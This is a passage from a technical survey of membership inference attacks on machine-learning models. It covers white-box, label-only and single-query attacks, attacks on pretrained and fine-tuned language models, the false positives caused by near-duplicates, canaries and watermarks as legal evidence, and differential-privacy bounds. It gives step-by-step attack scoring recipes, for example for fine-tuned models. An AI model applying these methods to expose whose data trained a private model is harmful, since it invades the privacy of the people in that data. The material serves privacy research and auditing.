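| Pictures of clothing | 0.507 | 0.578 | 0.594 | 0.63% | 0.89% |

The white-box attack also had the large advantage of using all the training records except the candidate. For example, at an exact minimum with no penalty on the weights, the gradients of all the training records add up to zero. An attacker can add up the known records' gradients at the target's weights. If the sum is zero, the candidate was not in the training set, and if it equals minus the candidate's gradient, it was in the set. Real training only gets near a minimum, so the evidence is noisier.

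If the attacker is missing some of the other records, the gradients of the missing records make the signal harder to detect. On a smaller version of the shopping task, the AUC was 0.791 with all the other records, 0.733 with 90% and 0.577 with 20%. LiRA reached 0.743 on the same task without knowing the other records. The white-box attack therefore suits an auditor inside the company better than an outsider.

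Suri and colleagues separated the value of the weights from the value of knowing the other records by giving two black-box attacks reference models trained on exactly those other records. These attacks had AUCs of 0.737 and 0.633, which suggests that the weights help. But neither attack used models trained with the candidate, as full LiRA does, so the control is incomplete. With a larger network on the shopping task, LiRA had an AUC of 0.843, compared with 0.691 for the white-box attack, and retuning the white-box attack raised its AUC only to 0.768.

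The white-box attack also detected different members than LiRA did. With thresholds that allowed about 30% false positives, each attack detected about 65% of 500 members, but they gave the same verdict on only 44%. Two independent attacks with these detection rates would agree on about 54%. The weights therefore seem to contain information that LiRA doesn't extract from the outputs.

### LeakBoost

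In *LeakBoost*, Taub, Grabovski and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gain, from an AUC of 0.53–0.62 to 0.81–0.88. Their attack starts from an image of random noise and adjusts it, usually for 80 or 120 steps, until it produces internal activations in the target model similar to those the candidate produces. It then passes the adjusted image to an existing white-box detector, which applies a likelihood ratio test to the gradient of the loss.

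The attacker needs the target's weights, activations and gradients, as well as data from the same population. Taub and colleagues also chose the attack's settings for each network using 2,000 known members and 2,000 known non-members, which few outsiders would have.

The headline figures cover three of the eight combinations of network and dataset. The table's AUC for the gap attack is 0.5 plus half the accuracy gap, calculated from the accuracies that Taub and colleagues report.

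| Data | Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | AUC, gap attack | AUC, detector alone | AUC, with LeakBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small vision transformer | 72.1% | 67.6% | 0.523 | 0.534 | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 94.0% | 80.1% | 0.570 | 0.578 | 0.885 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 98.5% | 89.6% | 0.545 | 0.557 | 0.546 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 99.8% | 89.5% | 0.552 | 0.584 | 0.530 |
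| CIFAR-100 | Small vision transformer | 59.8% | 37.8% | 0.610 | 0.624 | 0.838 |
| CIFAR-100 | AlexNet | 73.9% | 39.7% | 0.671 | 0.675 | 0.653 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 88.4% | 60.9% | 0.638 | 0.637 | 0.591 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 96.9% | 59.9% | 0.685 | 0.718 | 0.678 |

In the other five cases, LeakBoost lowered the detector's AUC and beat the gap attack by at most 0.001. Against AlexNet on CIFAR-100, however, the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate rose from 1.6% to 30.5% while the AUC fell, so AUC alone doesn't capture all of LeakBoost's effect.

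Surprisingly, the transformer, which fits its training data worst, appears to leak far more than a ResNet-18 that fits almost all of it. Taub and colleagues attribute this to differences in architecture, but they did not test this explanation or compare their attack with LiRA. The large gains need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

### Altered copies of the record

Sending the same record again tells the attacker nothing new if the model gives the same answer every time. Many attackers send slightly shifted or mirrored copies of a picture instead. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) note in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* that a model trained with such alterations can overfit to the altered copies too. In that case, each copy can provide some further evidence.

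In the CIFAR-10 tests described earlier, using 18 copies raised LiRA's true positive rate at low false positive rates by half, and RMIA's by about three quarters.

More copies help less and less because the answers are correlated. Suppose the attacker averages k scores, each with separation s, and any two have a correlation of ρ across retrainings. The average then has separation

s / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

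As the number of copies k grows, the separation approaches s/√ρ. With a correlation of 0.8, 18 copies multiply the separation by 1.11, and the limit is 1.12. If s is 1, accuracy rises from 69% to 71%, and the true positive rate at 0.1% false positives rises from 1.8% to 2.4%. If s is 0.1, accuracy rises only from 52.0% to 52.2%. Extra copies are therefore most useful for finding a few members with confidence, and they make little difference for a record that was near chance with one query.

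### Attackers who see only the label

If a service returns only the predicted class, an attacker who makes one query on the record itself can use only the gap attack. Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed that further queries can recover most of what the service hides. In logistic regression, the distance from a record to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, equals the size of the log-odds divided by the length of the weight vector. Measuring this distance therefore gives the attacker the same information as seeing the probability. They expected this to hold approximately for deep networks, which are close to linear near the data.

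An attacker who sees only labels can measure the distance to the decision boundary in two main ways. The first is to add random noise to the record many times and count how often the label stays the same. For a linear model and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the label stays the same in a share Φ(distance/σ) of the trials, so a share of 84% means the boundary is about one σ away. The second, more precise way is to start from a misclassified point and move along the boundary towards the record, querying the model at each step.

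This second method matched an attack that used all the probabilities when both were tested on overfitted networks trained on at most 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Defences that distort the probabilities but keep the labels had almost no effect on the second method. However, it needs many queries for each record: about 6,000 according to *OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024), and more than 20,000 according to *You Only Query Once* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024). A service can also easily notice such a burst of odd queries.

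### One crafted query

Training on a record raises its margin and the scores of similar inputs, which pushes the decision boundary away from the record. A member therefore tends to withstand a larger perturbation before its label changes. In the region between the old boundary and the new one, models give the record's label if they were trained on it and another label if they were not. Wu and colleagues call this region the improvement area, and the label of a single point in it can reveal membership.

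In the LiRA example, the hard picture's log-odds were centred on 0 for models trained without it and 4 for models trained with it, with a standard deviation of 1. If the attacker sends the picture unaltered, models trained without it get the label right half the time and models trained with it almost always do, so the advantage is 0.50. If the attacker alters the picture so that its log-odds fall by 2 under both kinds of model, the label is right 2% of the time for models trained without the picture and 98% of the time for models trained with it, and the advantage is 0.95. This is as much as the attacker could get from the exact log-odds of the original picture, because the best rule for two equally wide bell curves is a single threshold. For the easy picture, with centres at 6 and 6.5, the advantage is 0 without alteration and 0.20 with the right one.

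The attacker finds the alteration with reference models, so most of the computation happens before the query. YOQO, an attack by Wu and colleagues, searches for an input that 16 models trained without the record misclassify and 16 models trained with it classify correctly. A version that needs less computation uses only the models trained without the record and keeps the input close to the record. Against a small network trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, YOQO was 81.7% accurate, compared with 81.4% for the boundary method and 67.9% for the gap attack. On the shopping data, the boundary method was 74.2% accurate and YOQO 68.3%.

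YOQO gives only a yes or no, so the attacker can't make it stricter. OSLO, by Peng and colleagues, perturbs the record step by step until its correct class falls below a chosen probability on a separate set of reference models. It then sends the perturbed record to the target model and classifies the record as a member if the target still predicts the correct label. The attacker can make OSLO stricter by lowering the chosen probability, which makes the perturbation larger and reduces false positives.

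Peng and colleagues compared the highest precision that each label-only attack reached while finding at least 1% of the members. The target was a ResNet-18 trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, and half the candidates were members.

| Attack | Queries per record | Highest precision |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | about 700 | 61.3% |
| Boundary method (HopSkipJump) | about 6,000 | 64.5% |
| Altered copies | about 10 | 69.2% |
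| Boundary method (QEBA) | about 6,000 | 71.4% |
| OSLO | 1 | 96.2% |

OSLO's advantage comes from calibrating the perturbation to each record. The older attacks compare every record's distance with one global threshold, and many non-members lie far from the boundary because they are easy to classify. When Peng and colleagues used the same amount of perturbation for every record instead, OSLO found 2.3% of members at a false positive rate of 1.4%, barely better than guessing. Sending several perturbed versions of each record helped little, because the most heavily perturbed version decided the outcome.

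Tan and colleagues define a single-query adversary as one who gets the model's output on the record itself. YOQO and OSLO instead send one crafted input, so limits on what the record's own output reveals do not apply to them. Limits that hold even for an attacker who sees the weights still apply.

Crafted queries also become less effective when the model retains less about its training data. Wu and colleagues trained their small network with increasingly strong penalties on the weights and measured each attack's accuracy.

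| Strength of penalty | Gap attack | YOQO, one query | Boundary method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 60.1% | 72.3% | 71.8% |
| 0.02 | 54.1% | 68.7% | 70.0% |
| 0.04 | 52.3% | 57.7% | 55.7% |

The strong penalties also made training unstable and lowered test accuracy. At every penalty strength, the crafted query and the thousands of boundary queries gave similar results, with differences small enough to be due to chance.

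## How well does membership inference work on large language models?

The networks discussed so far mostly sort a record into one of a few classes. A large language model instead predicts text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, so a text of 500 tokens amounts to 500 classification problems. The correct answer to each is the next token in the text, so the attacker needs no separate label. The usual score is the average loss per token, which is −log p averaged over the text, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. The loss is measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm), and one pass of the text through the model gives all the values.

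Most of a large language model's training text is pretraining data, which consists of up to trillions of tokens, largely from the web. Developers usually pass over this data about once. Before the model trains on a document, its loss on that document is a test loss. Any gap between training and test loss must come from the lasting effect of a single update, so the gap is small.

It is also unclear what counts as a record. Developers pack documents into fixed-length chunks, the same news story may appear on a hundred sites with small differences, and a publisher may care about a whole archive rather than one article.

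### Strong attacks on pretrained models

Training large language models is expensive, so most researchers attacked them without training reference models. These attacks did badly, but it was unclear whether the attacks were weak or the models revealed little about their training data. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models with the GPT-2 architecture and ran LiRA using the loss as the score instead of the log-odds.

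As in the original LiRA experiments, the team trained every model on a random half of a fixed pool of text, here from C4, a public web dataset. Most attacks used 128 reference models. Each model was trained for one pass over its data, with 20 tokens per parameter, following the "Chinchilla" scaling law for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. The largest model trained on about 20 billion tokens.

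| Parameters | Training documents | AUC | Accuracy if scores followed equally wide bell curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.5 million | 0.592 | 57% |
| 85 million | 4.25 million | 0.699 | 64% |
| 140 million | 7 million | 0.678 | 63% |
| 302 million | 15.1 million | 0.689 | 64% |
| 489 million | 24.4 million | 0.547 | 53% |
| 604 million | 30.2 million | 0.654 | 61% |
| 1,018 million | 50.9 million | 0.553 | 54% |

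The AUC stayed below 0.7. More reference models would have helped little. On the 140-million-parameter model, doubling the number of reference models trained on each document from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by 0.2%.

All the models in the table have the same number of parameters per training token, so the team expected them to be about equally vulnerable. They suspect that small differences between training runs explain part of the irregular pattern. When they trained every model on the same 8.3 million documents, the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate rose steadily with model size. This increase agrees with the √(d/n) rule for the averaging classifier, at least in direction.

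The attack worked much better when the team trained models in ways that differed from ordinary practice. In the next table, the rows for the 140-million-parameter model come from two long training runs that the team attacked at several points along the way.

| Parameters | Training documents | Passes over the data | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 2.2 million | 1 | 0.620 |
| 44 million | 1.1 million | 2 | 0.744 |
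| 140 million | 7 million | 1 | 0.573 |
| 140 million | 7 million | 10 | 0.797 |
| 140 million | 0.5 million | 1 | 0.604 |
| 140 million | 0.5 million | 2 | 0.864 |
| 140 million | 0.5 million | 3 | 0.944 |
| 140 million | 0.5 million | 13 | close to 1 |

The two 44-million-parameter models processed the same number of tokens, so the difference between them comes from repeated passes over the data, not from longer training. Each additional pass lowers the loss on training documents more than on unseen ones, as in the networks of Tan and colleagues, and the attack improves as this gap widens.

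Shrinking the dataset without repeating it has a less regular effect. For a 140-million-parameter model trained for one pass, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million documents and fell below 0.7 for much smaller and much larger sets. The drop for small sets may only mean that the model had learned too little overall, since 50,000 documents in batches of 128 give about 390 training steps.

### Decisions that change with the random seed

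Hayes and colleagues also object to relying on averages. They trained 127 target models, each with 302 million parameters, on the same 500,000 documents, changing only the random seed that sets the order of the data, and attacked each with the same reference models. The AUC was stable at about 0.75. But at a false positive rate of 2%, the attack's decisions on 18% of the members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, because it identified each of them as a member for about half the targets and missed it for the other half.

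Hayes and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that a correct answer on such a document isn't reliable evidence of membership. Suppose an attack flags a document in half of the models trained on it and in 1% of the models not trained on it. Although the attack misses the document in the other half, a flag raises the odds of membership fiftyfold. The reliability of a flag depends on how often the attack flags the same document in models not trained on it. This experiment can't measure that, because all 127 targets were trained on the same documents.

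Documents that came late in training were easier to detect, which explains part of the instability. Longer documents and those with rarer words also tended to be easier to detect.

### What one exposure adds

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest measurement of the gap. The team used OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data and the order in which training used it. They repeated the model's training on its last 50 billion tokens, which followed 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, and replaced 0.135% of those 50 billion tokens with documents of their own. They had matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to include in the training data. The reference was the institute's own released model, which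 was trained from the same starting point on otherwise identical data.

Training on a new document that the team inserted once raised its average log-probability by 0.0221 nats per token more than that of its held-out partner, on average. This is an increase of about 2% in the probability of a typical token. If every document's average loss were below 5 nats, the theorem of Yeom and colleagues would guarantee an advantage of only 0.0221/5, or 0.004, which is an accuracy of 50.2%. In practice, attacks that used only the target model had AUCs within 0.07 of 0.5.

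With the reference model, the AUC rose to 0.767. If the scores of members and non-members followed normal distributions with equal variance, an attack with that AUC would catch about 10% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. The actual attack caught 3.8%, partly because training on some scientific papers makes all similar papers more probable. The log-probability of arXiv papers that the team never inserted rose by 0.042 nats per token, nearly twice the extra gain from inserting a paper. Using a separate threshold for each source raised the share of members caught to 16.5%, and a score that also standardizes each token's contribution raised it to 31.4%. No real attacker has this reference model, but a reference model trained on the same data in a different order kept 92% of the AUC's margin above chance.

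Evidence adds up across documents, much as it did across genetic variants in Homer and colleagues' DNA test. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues could detect training on a collection 80% of the time at a 5% false positive rate. They needed 87 pairs when their only reference was the public checkpoint from before the final training stage.

Repetition helps the attack even more. For papers inserted up to 32 times, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, and the attack began to catch most members at a 1% false positive rate somewhere between four and eight copies. But documents seen only once, during the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates, kept at most 21% of their peak gain. Later fine-tuning into a chat assistant left 89% of the average effect in place.

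These numbers come from a model with a billion parameters. The insertions were made late in training, and each was aligned with the start of a text window, which makes detection easier. Commercial models are much larger, and nobody has published a comparable experiment on one.

### Why earlier attacks looked better

Several earlier papers reported AUCs of about 0.8 against pretrained language models, but most of these papers drew members and non-members from different populations, which violates the rules of the membership game.

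The best-known benchmark, WikiMIA, uses Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after January 1, 2023 as non-members. These dates make membership nearly certain, but they also make the two groups differ in content. Anyone can tell without a model that an article about a 2023 referendum wasn't in an older training set. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Das, Zhang and Tramèr trained a classifier on word counts alone, without querying the language model. At a false positive rate of 5%, it identified 94.7% of WikiMIA's members, far more than the best published attack on the benchmark.

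Removing duplicates can create the same problem. Pythia, a family of open models, has a version trained on a deduplicated copy of a public collection called the Pile, and some benchmarks take their non-members from the Pile's validation set. If a rare document occurs twice in the training set, deduplication removes one copy, but if it occurs twice in the validation set, both copies survive because the benchmark compares validation texts only with the training set. Members and non-members then have different mixtures of texts, and a word-counting classifier reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on some splits of this kind.

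Wang and colleagues avoid both problems by using the shuffled order of the training data. They took a Pythia model from step 97,000, when it was about 95% of the way through its first pass over the data. Texts from before that step are members and texts from after it are non-members. Because the order was random, both groups come from the same population. Classifiers that used only the text scored AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

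On this clean split, Wang and colleagues tested six published attacks that need no reference models on five models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. All 30 AUCs lay between 0.487 and 0.513, with a standard error of about 0.013. One attack identified 2.5% of members at a 1% false positive rate on the smallest model, but not on the larger ones. They did not test attacks that use reference models, like LiRA, so their result is consistent with the higher AUCs of Hayes and colleagues. Without a reference model, the differences between texts hide a 2% change in a token's probability.

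### Near-duplicates

Even when members and non-members are split fairly, a positive result may not mean that an example was in the training data. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022), Rezaei and Liu found that attacks often mistake non-members that closely resemble a member for members, and pointed out that a company accused in court could use this to discredit the auditor.

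Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this error on real text in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*. From CC-News, a collection of news articles, they took 200 that also exist in slightly different versions, as happens when many outlets run the same agency story. They fine-tuned copies of Pythia-2.8B on different training sets and calibrated LiRA in the usual way, with a "without" curve from models trained on neither the article nor its near-duplicates. Then they tested it on models trained on the near-duplicates but not the article.

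At a nominal false positive rate of 1%, the attack labelled 99.7% of these articles as members, although they were absent from the training data. Articles without near-duplicates did not cause this error, so the threshold was sound. For GPT-2, a smaller model, near-duplicates raised the false positive rate on Wikipedia text from 1.4% to 81%.

The reason is that "the article is absent" covers two situations, and the usual calibration checks only one of them. If a share π of the absent candidates have near-duplicates in the training data, the real false positive rate is

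(1 − π) × (rate without near-duplicates) + π × (rate with near-duplicates).

If only one absent article in ten has a near-duplicate in the training data, a nominal rate of 1% becomes 10.9%.

Deduplicating the training data did not fix this. After the team removed texts that shared at least 80% of their five-token sequences and retrained the model, the attack still had false positive rates of at least 92%, against a nominal rate of 5%, for articles whose remaining near-duplicates shared between 50% and 80%. Paraphrases that used different words produced a rate of only 10%, so the attack responds mostly to wording.

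An attacker who knows that near-duplicates of a text were in the training set can sometimes still detect whether the exact text was there too. On the Wikipedia articles, a version of LiRA calibrated with the near-duplicates present separated members from non-members almost perfectly. But in image classifiers, near-duplicates largely substituted for the original picture, so there was little left to detect. Few outsiders know which near-duplicates a developer collected, so Liu and colleagues recommend that auditors claim only that the model trained on the text or something very close to it.

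How much that weakens a claim depends on who makes it. Which copy the developer used may not matter to a news agency whose story ran on fifty sites, but it matters a great deal to one of those sites.

### Fine-tuned models

Developers often fine-tune a language model for several passes on a small private dataset, such as a company's emails, so each text has a more detectable effect on the model. If the model started from a public one, the attacker also doesn't need to train a reference model. The public model is a good reference because it was not trained on the private data.

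*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, JetBrains, ACL 2026) presents an attack that exploits this. The attack runs the text once through each model and looks only at positions where the fine-tuned model's most likely token is wrong.

1. At each of these positions, subtract the log-probability that the public model gives the correct token from the one that the fine-tuned model gives it.
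2. Add up all the increases, and add up the sizes of all the decreases.
3. Divide the first total by the second, and answer "member" if the ratio is high enough.

If a text had three such positions, with changes of +0.5, +0.3 and −0.2, its score would be 0.8/0.2, or 4. The method uses these positions because, as in logistic regression, one training step raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, so the scores of tokens that the model already predicts confidently barely change.

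The team fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 news texts of 128 tokens each and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. A global threshold on the average loss had an AUC of 0.742 and identified 5.5% of the members at a 1% false positive rate. Comparing the average loss with that of the public model raised the AUC to 0.961 and the share of members identified to 14.7%. The new score had an AUC of 0.993 and identified 82.6% of the members at the same false positive rate.

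For the new attack on the same news texts, the fine-tuning method mattered more than the size of the model. LoRA, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning, freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices.

| Model | Fine-tuning | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives | Members caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Full | 0.993 | 82.6% | 33.1% |
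| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | LoRA | 0.553 | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | Full | 0.998 | 98.6% | 96.1% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | LoRA | 0.835 | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | Full | 0.999 | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | LoRA | 0.840 | 17.6% | 4.3% |

LoRA reduced the leak at every model size, but by less for larger models. On a different set of news articles, the attack identified 46.7% of the members of a LoRA-tuned Llama-2's training set. The team tried only one LoRA configuration, and a model that learns less from its fine-tuning data will reveal less of it. JetBrains warns in *Our Research on Membership Inference Attacks and Preventing Privacy Leaks* against treating LoRA as complete protection.

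As with pretraining, the model leaks more as the gap between training and test loss grows. In a separate test on GPT-2-XL, Ilić and colleagues found that the AUC rose from 0.895 after one pass to 0.957 after three as the gap widened. Three measurements can't establish a general relationship, but a single pass over a small dataset already revealed more than ten passes did in the 7-million-document run of Hayes and colleagues.

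Access to the public model from before fine-tuning matters just as much for attacks on diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of generating text from left to right. In *JUMP*, Jun and No (2026) attacked two fine-tuned diffusion language models. Averaged over six kinds of text, the AUCs were 0.902 and 0.942 with the original model as a reference, and 0.609 and 0.638 without it.

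Near-duplicates also cause false positives in these attacks. Liu and colleagues ran the JetBrains attack on their news articles that were absent from the training data. It flagged 63% of them as members, although its nominal false positive rate was 5%.

### Can an attack prove that a model trained on someone's data?

Authors and publishers who sue AI companies want to use membership inference as evidence. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that it can't serve this purpose for a commercial model, however good the attacks become.

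They treat an accusation as a statistical test. To convince a judge, the owner of a text has to show that the false positive rate is low, meaning that a model trained without the text would rarely behave as the accused model does. Measuring this rate would require retraining the model without the text, but the owner doesn't know the rest of the training set or the exact training procedure, and couldn't afford to repeat the training anyway.

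Testing the one available model on other texts does not show how often an attack would wrongly accuse a developer of training on a particular text. Suppose half of the models not trained on a certain article have a loss of 0 on it and the other half have a loss of 1, while their loss on every other unseen article is always 1. An attack that accuses the developer whenever the loss is below 0.5 would be wrong about that article for half of these models, but its false positive rate on the other articles would be zero.

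Zhang and colleagues find further problems with each way of choosing the comparison texts. Texts published after the model's training cutoff differ from older ones, as in WikiMIA. Texts from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but using them limits the test to texts from around that date. The developer may also have collected that source much earlier, in which case the model was not trained on any of the supposed members.

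An owner could also keep alternative versions of a text unpublished and check whether the model gives the published one a higher probability. But publishing a text affects other texts. If J. K. Rowling had picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also contained Leo Osborne, a model trained only on Wikipedia would give the real books a higher probability than copies with the name changed, because Wikipedia contains a lot about Harry Potter.

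Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence instead. One is a canary, a random string that the owner hides in a page before publishing it, for example in the page's code where readers won't notice it. The owner draws the string from a set of N possible strings, and later ranks all N by the model's loss. For any fixed model, at most k of the strings can be among the k lowest. If the model's training did not depend on which string the owner drew, the chance that the drawn one is among them is therefore at most

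k / N.

If the canary has the lowest loss among 1,000 candidates, the false positive rate is at most 0.1%, and the owner doesn't need to know anything about the training set. But the owner must have planted the canary in advance, and a single copy may affect the model too little to be detected. The results of Banaei and colleagues suggest that repeating one canary across several pages would help, unless the developer's deduplication removes the copies.

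Another method is watermarking. The owner uses a secret random key to split the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then writes, or has software write, text that slightly favours the green ones. A model trained on enough of this text will also favour green tokens, so the owner can count them in its output and calculate how unlikely the excess would be by chance. According to Zhang and colleagues, this works with high confidence when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark. Few owners supply that much of a large model's pretraining data, so the method suits fine-tuning better.

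The last is extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt. Such a match almost never happens by chance, but extraction also misses most members. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 documents that LiRA rated most likely to be members, 713 of which were members, and calculated the probability that the model would continue the first 50 tokens of each with the next 50. The highest probability was 0.7%, and most were below 10⁻⁴³.

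One possible reply is to control the errors statistically. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) offers a procedure that can be added to existing attacks to limit the expected share of accusations that are false. That would help an auditor who has suitable non-members. But any such guarantee depends on known non-members or on assumptions about them, so it doesn't obviously help an owner who has neither.

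The objection also applies only when an outsider accuses a developer whose training set is secret. Developers can hold out random documents before training and measure the false positive rate directly, and if the training data are public, anyone can search them.

A publisher could also use the coin flip from Banaei and colleagues by preparing pairs of similar documents, publishing one of each pair at random and keeping the other private. If the model's training did not depend on the coin flips, the published document in each pair is equally likely to have the higher or the lower loss, and the chance that it has the lower loss in all of 13 pairs is 1 in 8,192. This is the canary test with two candidates per pair, and it has the same weakness as the Harry Potter example. If other sites quote the published documents, the model may assign them a higher probability without having trained on the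 originals.

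## What can guarantee that the attacker stays near chance?

When one attack fails, another may still succeed. Global thresholds came close to chance on networks that LiRA could still exploit, and a future attack may beat LiRA. A guarantee has to cover every attack, and the main way to get one is to train the model with differential privacy.

### Clipping and noise

A training algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets that differ in one record and any set R of possible models,

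P(model in R, training on one set) ≤ e^ε · P(model in R, training on the other) + δ.

When ε is near 0, training on either set produces almost the same distribution of models. The small number δ allows for rare exceptions, and developers often set it to about one divided by the number of records.

Neural networks usually get this property from DP-SGD, a modified version of stochastic gradient descent. Each training step works as follows.

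1. Draw a random batch of records.
2. Compute each record's gradient separately. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that tells the learner how to change the weights to reduce the loss on that record.
3. Shorten any gradient whose length exceeds a limit C to exactly that length.
4. Add up the gradients, add Gaussian noise to every number in the sum, and update the weights with the result.

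Clipping limits how much one record can change the sum of the gradients, and the noise hides changes of that size. Without clipping, one unusual record could have a gradient too large for any fixed amount of noise to hide.

### From ε to advantage

Start with δ = 0. An attacker's strategy is a set R of models for which the attacker answers "member", so the true positive rate (TPR) is the probability of R after training with the record, and the false positive rate (FPR) is its probability after training without it. The definition gives

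TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR.

Subtracting FPR from both sides gives an advantage of at most (e^ε − 1) · FPR. Since FPR is at most 1, the advantage is at most e^ε − 1, which is the bound of Yeom and colleagues.

That bound uses the definition only once. It applies equally to the models for which the attacker answers "non-member":

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR).

Adding the two inequalities, and writing A for the advantage TPR − FPR, gives 1 + A ≤ e^ε · (1 − A), and so

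A ≤ (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1).

With δ above 0, the numerator becomes e^ε − 1 + 2δ, which hardly changes the result.

| ε | Bound of Yeom and colleagues | Tighter bound | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.050 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 1.72 (no limit) | 0.462 | 73.1% |
| 4 | 53.6 (no limit) | 0.964 | 98.2% |

So ε alone guarantees that the attacker stays near chance only when it is around 0.1 or lower. The same definition also implies that, with δ = 0, seeing the model can raise the odds of membership by a factor of at most e^ε. If 1 candidate in 100 is a member, the attacker can be at most 2.7% confident that a particular candidate is a member at ε = 1, and at most 36% confident at ε = 4.

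### Why Gaussian noise protects better than ε suggests

The bound in the table holds for every algorithm with a given ε. Mahloujifar and colleagues show that the Gaussian noise in DP-SGD limits the attacker much more than this bound implies. For one DP-SGD setting with ε = 4, they get a maximum advantage of about 0.36, whereas earlier conversions from ε gave about 0.97.

The analysis assumes an attacker who knows every training record except the target and sees the noisy sum from every step. Suppose the target record can move the sum by at most r, and the noise has standard deviation σ.

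1. Look at the last step, with everything before it fixed. The attacker sees a draw from one of two bell curves whose centres are at most r apart.
2. Replace this step with a draw from two curves exactly r apart, which ignores the earlier steps. The replacement cannot make the attacker's task harder.
3. The new step doesn't depend on the others, so it can move to the front. Repeat the argument with the step that is now last, until every step is a plain Gaussian draw.
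4. T independent draws, each with a separation of r/σ, are worth one draw with a separation of √T · r/σ.

If every step uses all the records, the advantage is therefore at most 2Φ(√T · r / (2σ)) − 1, which is the formula for two bell curves with s = √T · r/σ. To hold the attacker to 52% accuracy over 10,000 steps, σ must be 1,000 times r. Training can still work with this much noise because the sum of a million gradients can be far larger, which is why privacy reduces accuracy less when the training set is large. When each step uses a random batch, the attacker does not know which steps included the record. The bound then has no simple formula, and Mahloujifar and colleagues estimate it by simulation.

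The gap between 0.36 and 0.97 arises because a single (ε, δ) pair bounds the attacker's performance only loosely. The trade-off curve gives the share of members that the best attacker misses at each false positive rate, so it is the ROC curve turned upside down. An (ε, δ) pair only guarantees that the ROC curve lies below a straight line of slope e^ε and below that line's mirror image. Gaussian noise with ε = 4 and a δ of about one in 100,000 corresponds to a separation of 0.93, and its ROC curve runs far below those lines almost everywhere.

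| False positive rate | Members found, highest share that ε = 4 allows | Members found, highest share under Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 98.8% | 68% |
| 1.8% | 98.2% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0066% | 0.0066% |

The line touches the curve near a false positive rate of one in a million, where an attacker flags almost nobody but has very strong evidence against the few it flags. Advantage depends instead on the middle of the curve. It is highest in the first row, where a 68% true positive rate minus a 32% false positive rate gives 0.36. The straight lines would put the highest advantage in the second row, at 0.96.

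The figure of 0.36 applies to distinguishing a model trained with the record from one trained on the same data without it. In the ordinary membership game, the training set has a fixed size, so a model that did not train on the record trained on another one instead. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that the advantage may then be twice as high, up to 0.72 in this example.

A single-query adversary sees far less than this attacker, since the model computes its answer from the final weights alone. Processing what this attacker sees cannot add information about membership, so the limit holds whether an adversary makes one query, makes thousands or has the weights themselves. It also holds for tricks like the hidden even or odd decimal, which defeated the stability-based limit.

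### Randomness that comes with the data

Differential privacy assumes that the attacker may know, or even choose, all the other training records. Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci (2023), in *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy*, assume instead that the attacker knows only the population they were drawn from. The other records are then random from the attacker's point of view, and this randomness can hide a record without any added noise.

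Their guarantee limits the whole trade-off curve between false positives and false negatives, averaged over records drawn from the population. The attacker may use more of the allowed false positives on records that are easy to recognize. An algorithm satisfies the guarantee with parameter μ if no such attacker does better than someone guessing which of two bell curves, μ standard deviations apart, a single number came from. Accuracy is then at most Φ(μ/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

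For a single training step, the attacker sees the average of n gradients, each with d numbers. This is the problem of the published average again, and for a typical record without added noise the answer is again

μ ≈ √(d/n),

where n is the batch size and d the number of weights in training. Added noise works like a larger batch. If τ is the standard deviation of the noise in the average and C the clipping limit, n grows to n + τ²n²/C². A further formula combines the steps of a whole training run.

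*Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* tests 20 privacy levels on three small models and calculates how much noise each level needs. The table gives the strictest level that needs no noise.

| Data | Weights in training | Strictest μ without noise | Accuracy this allows the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
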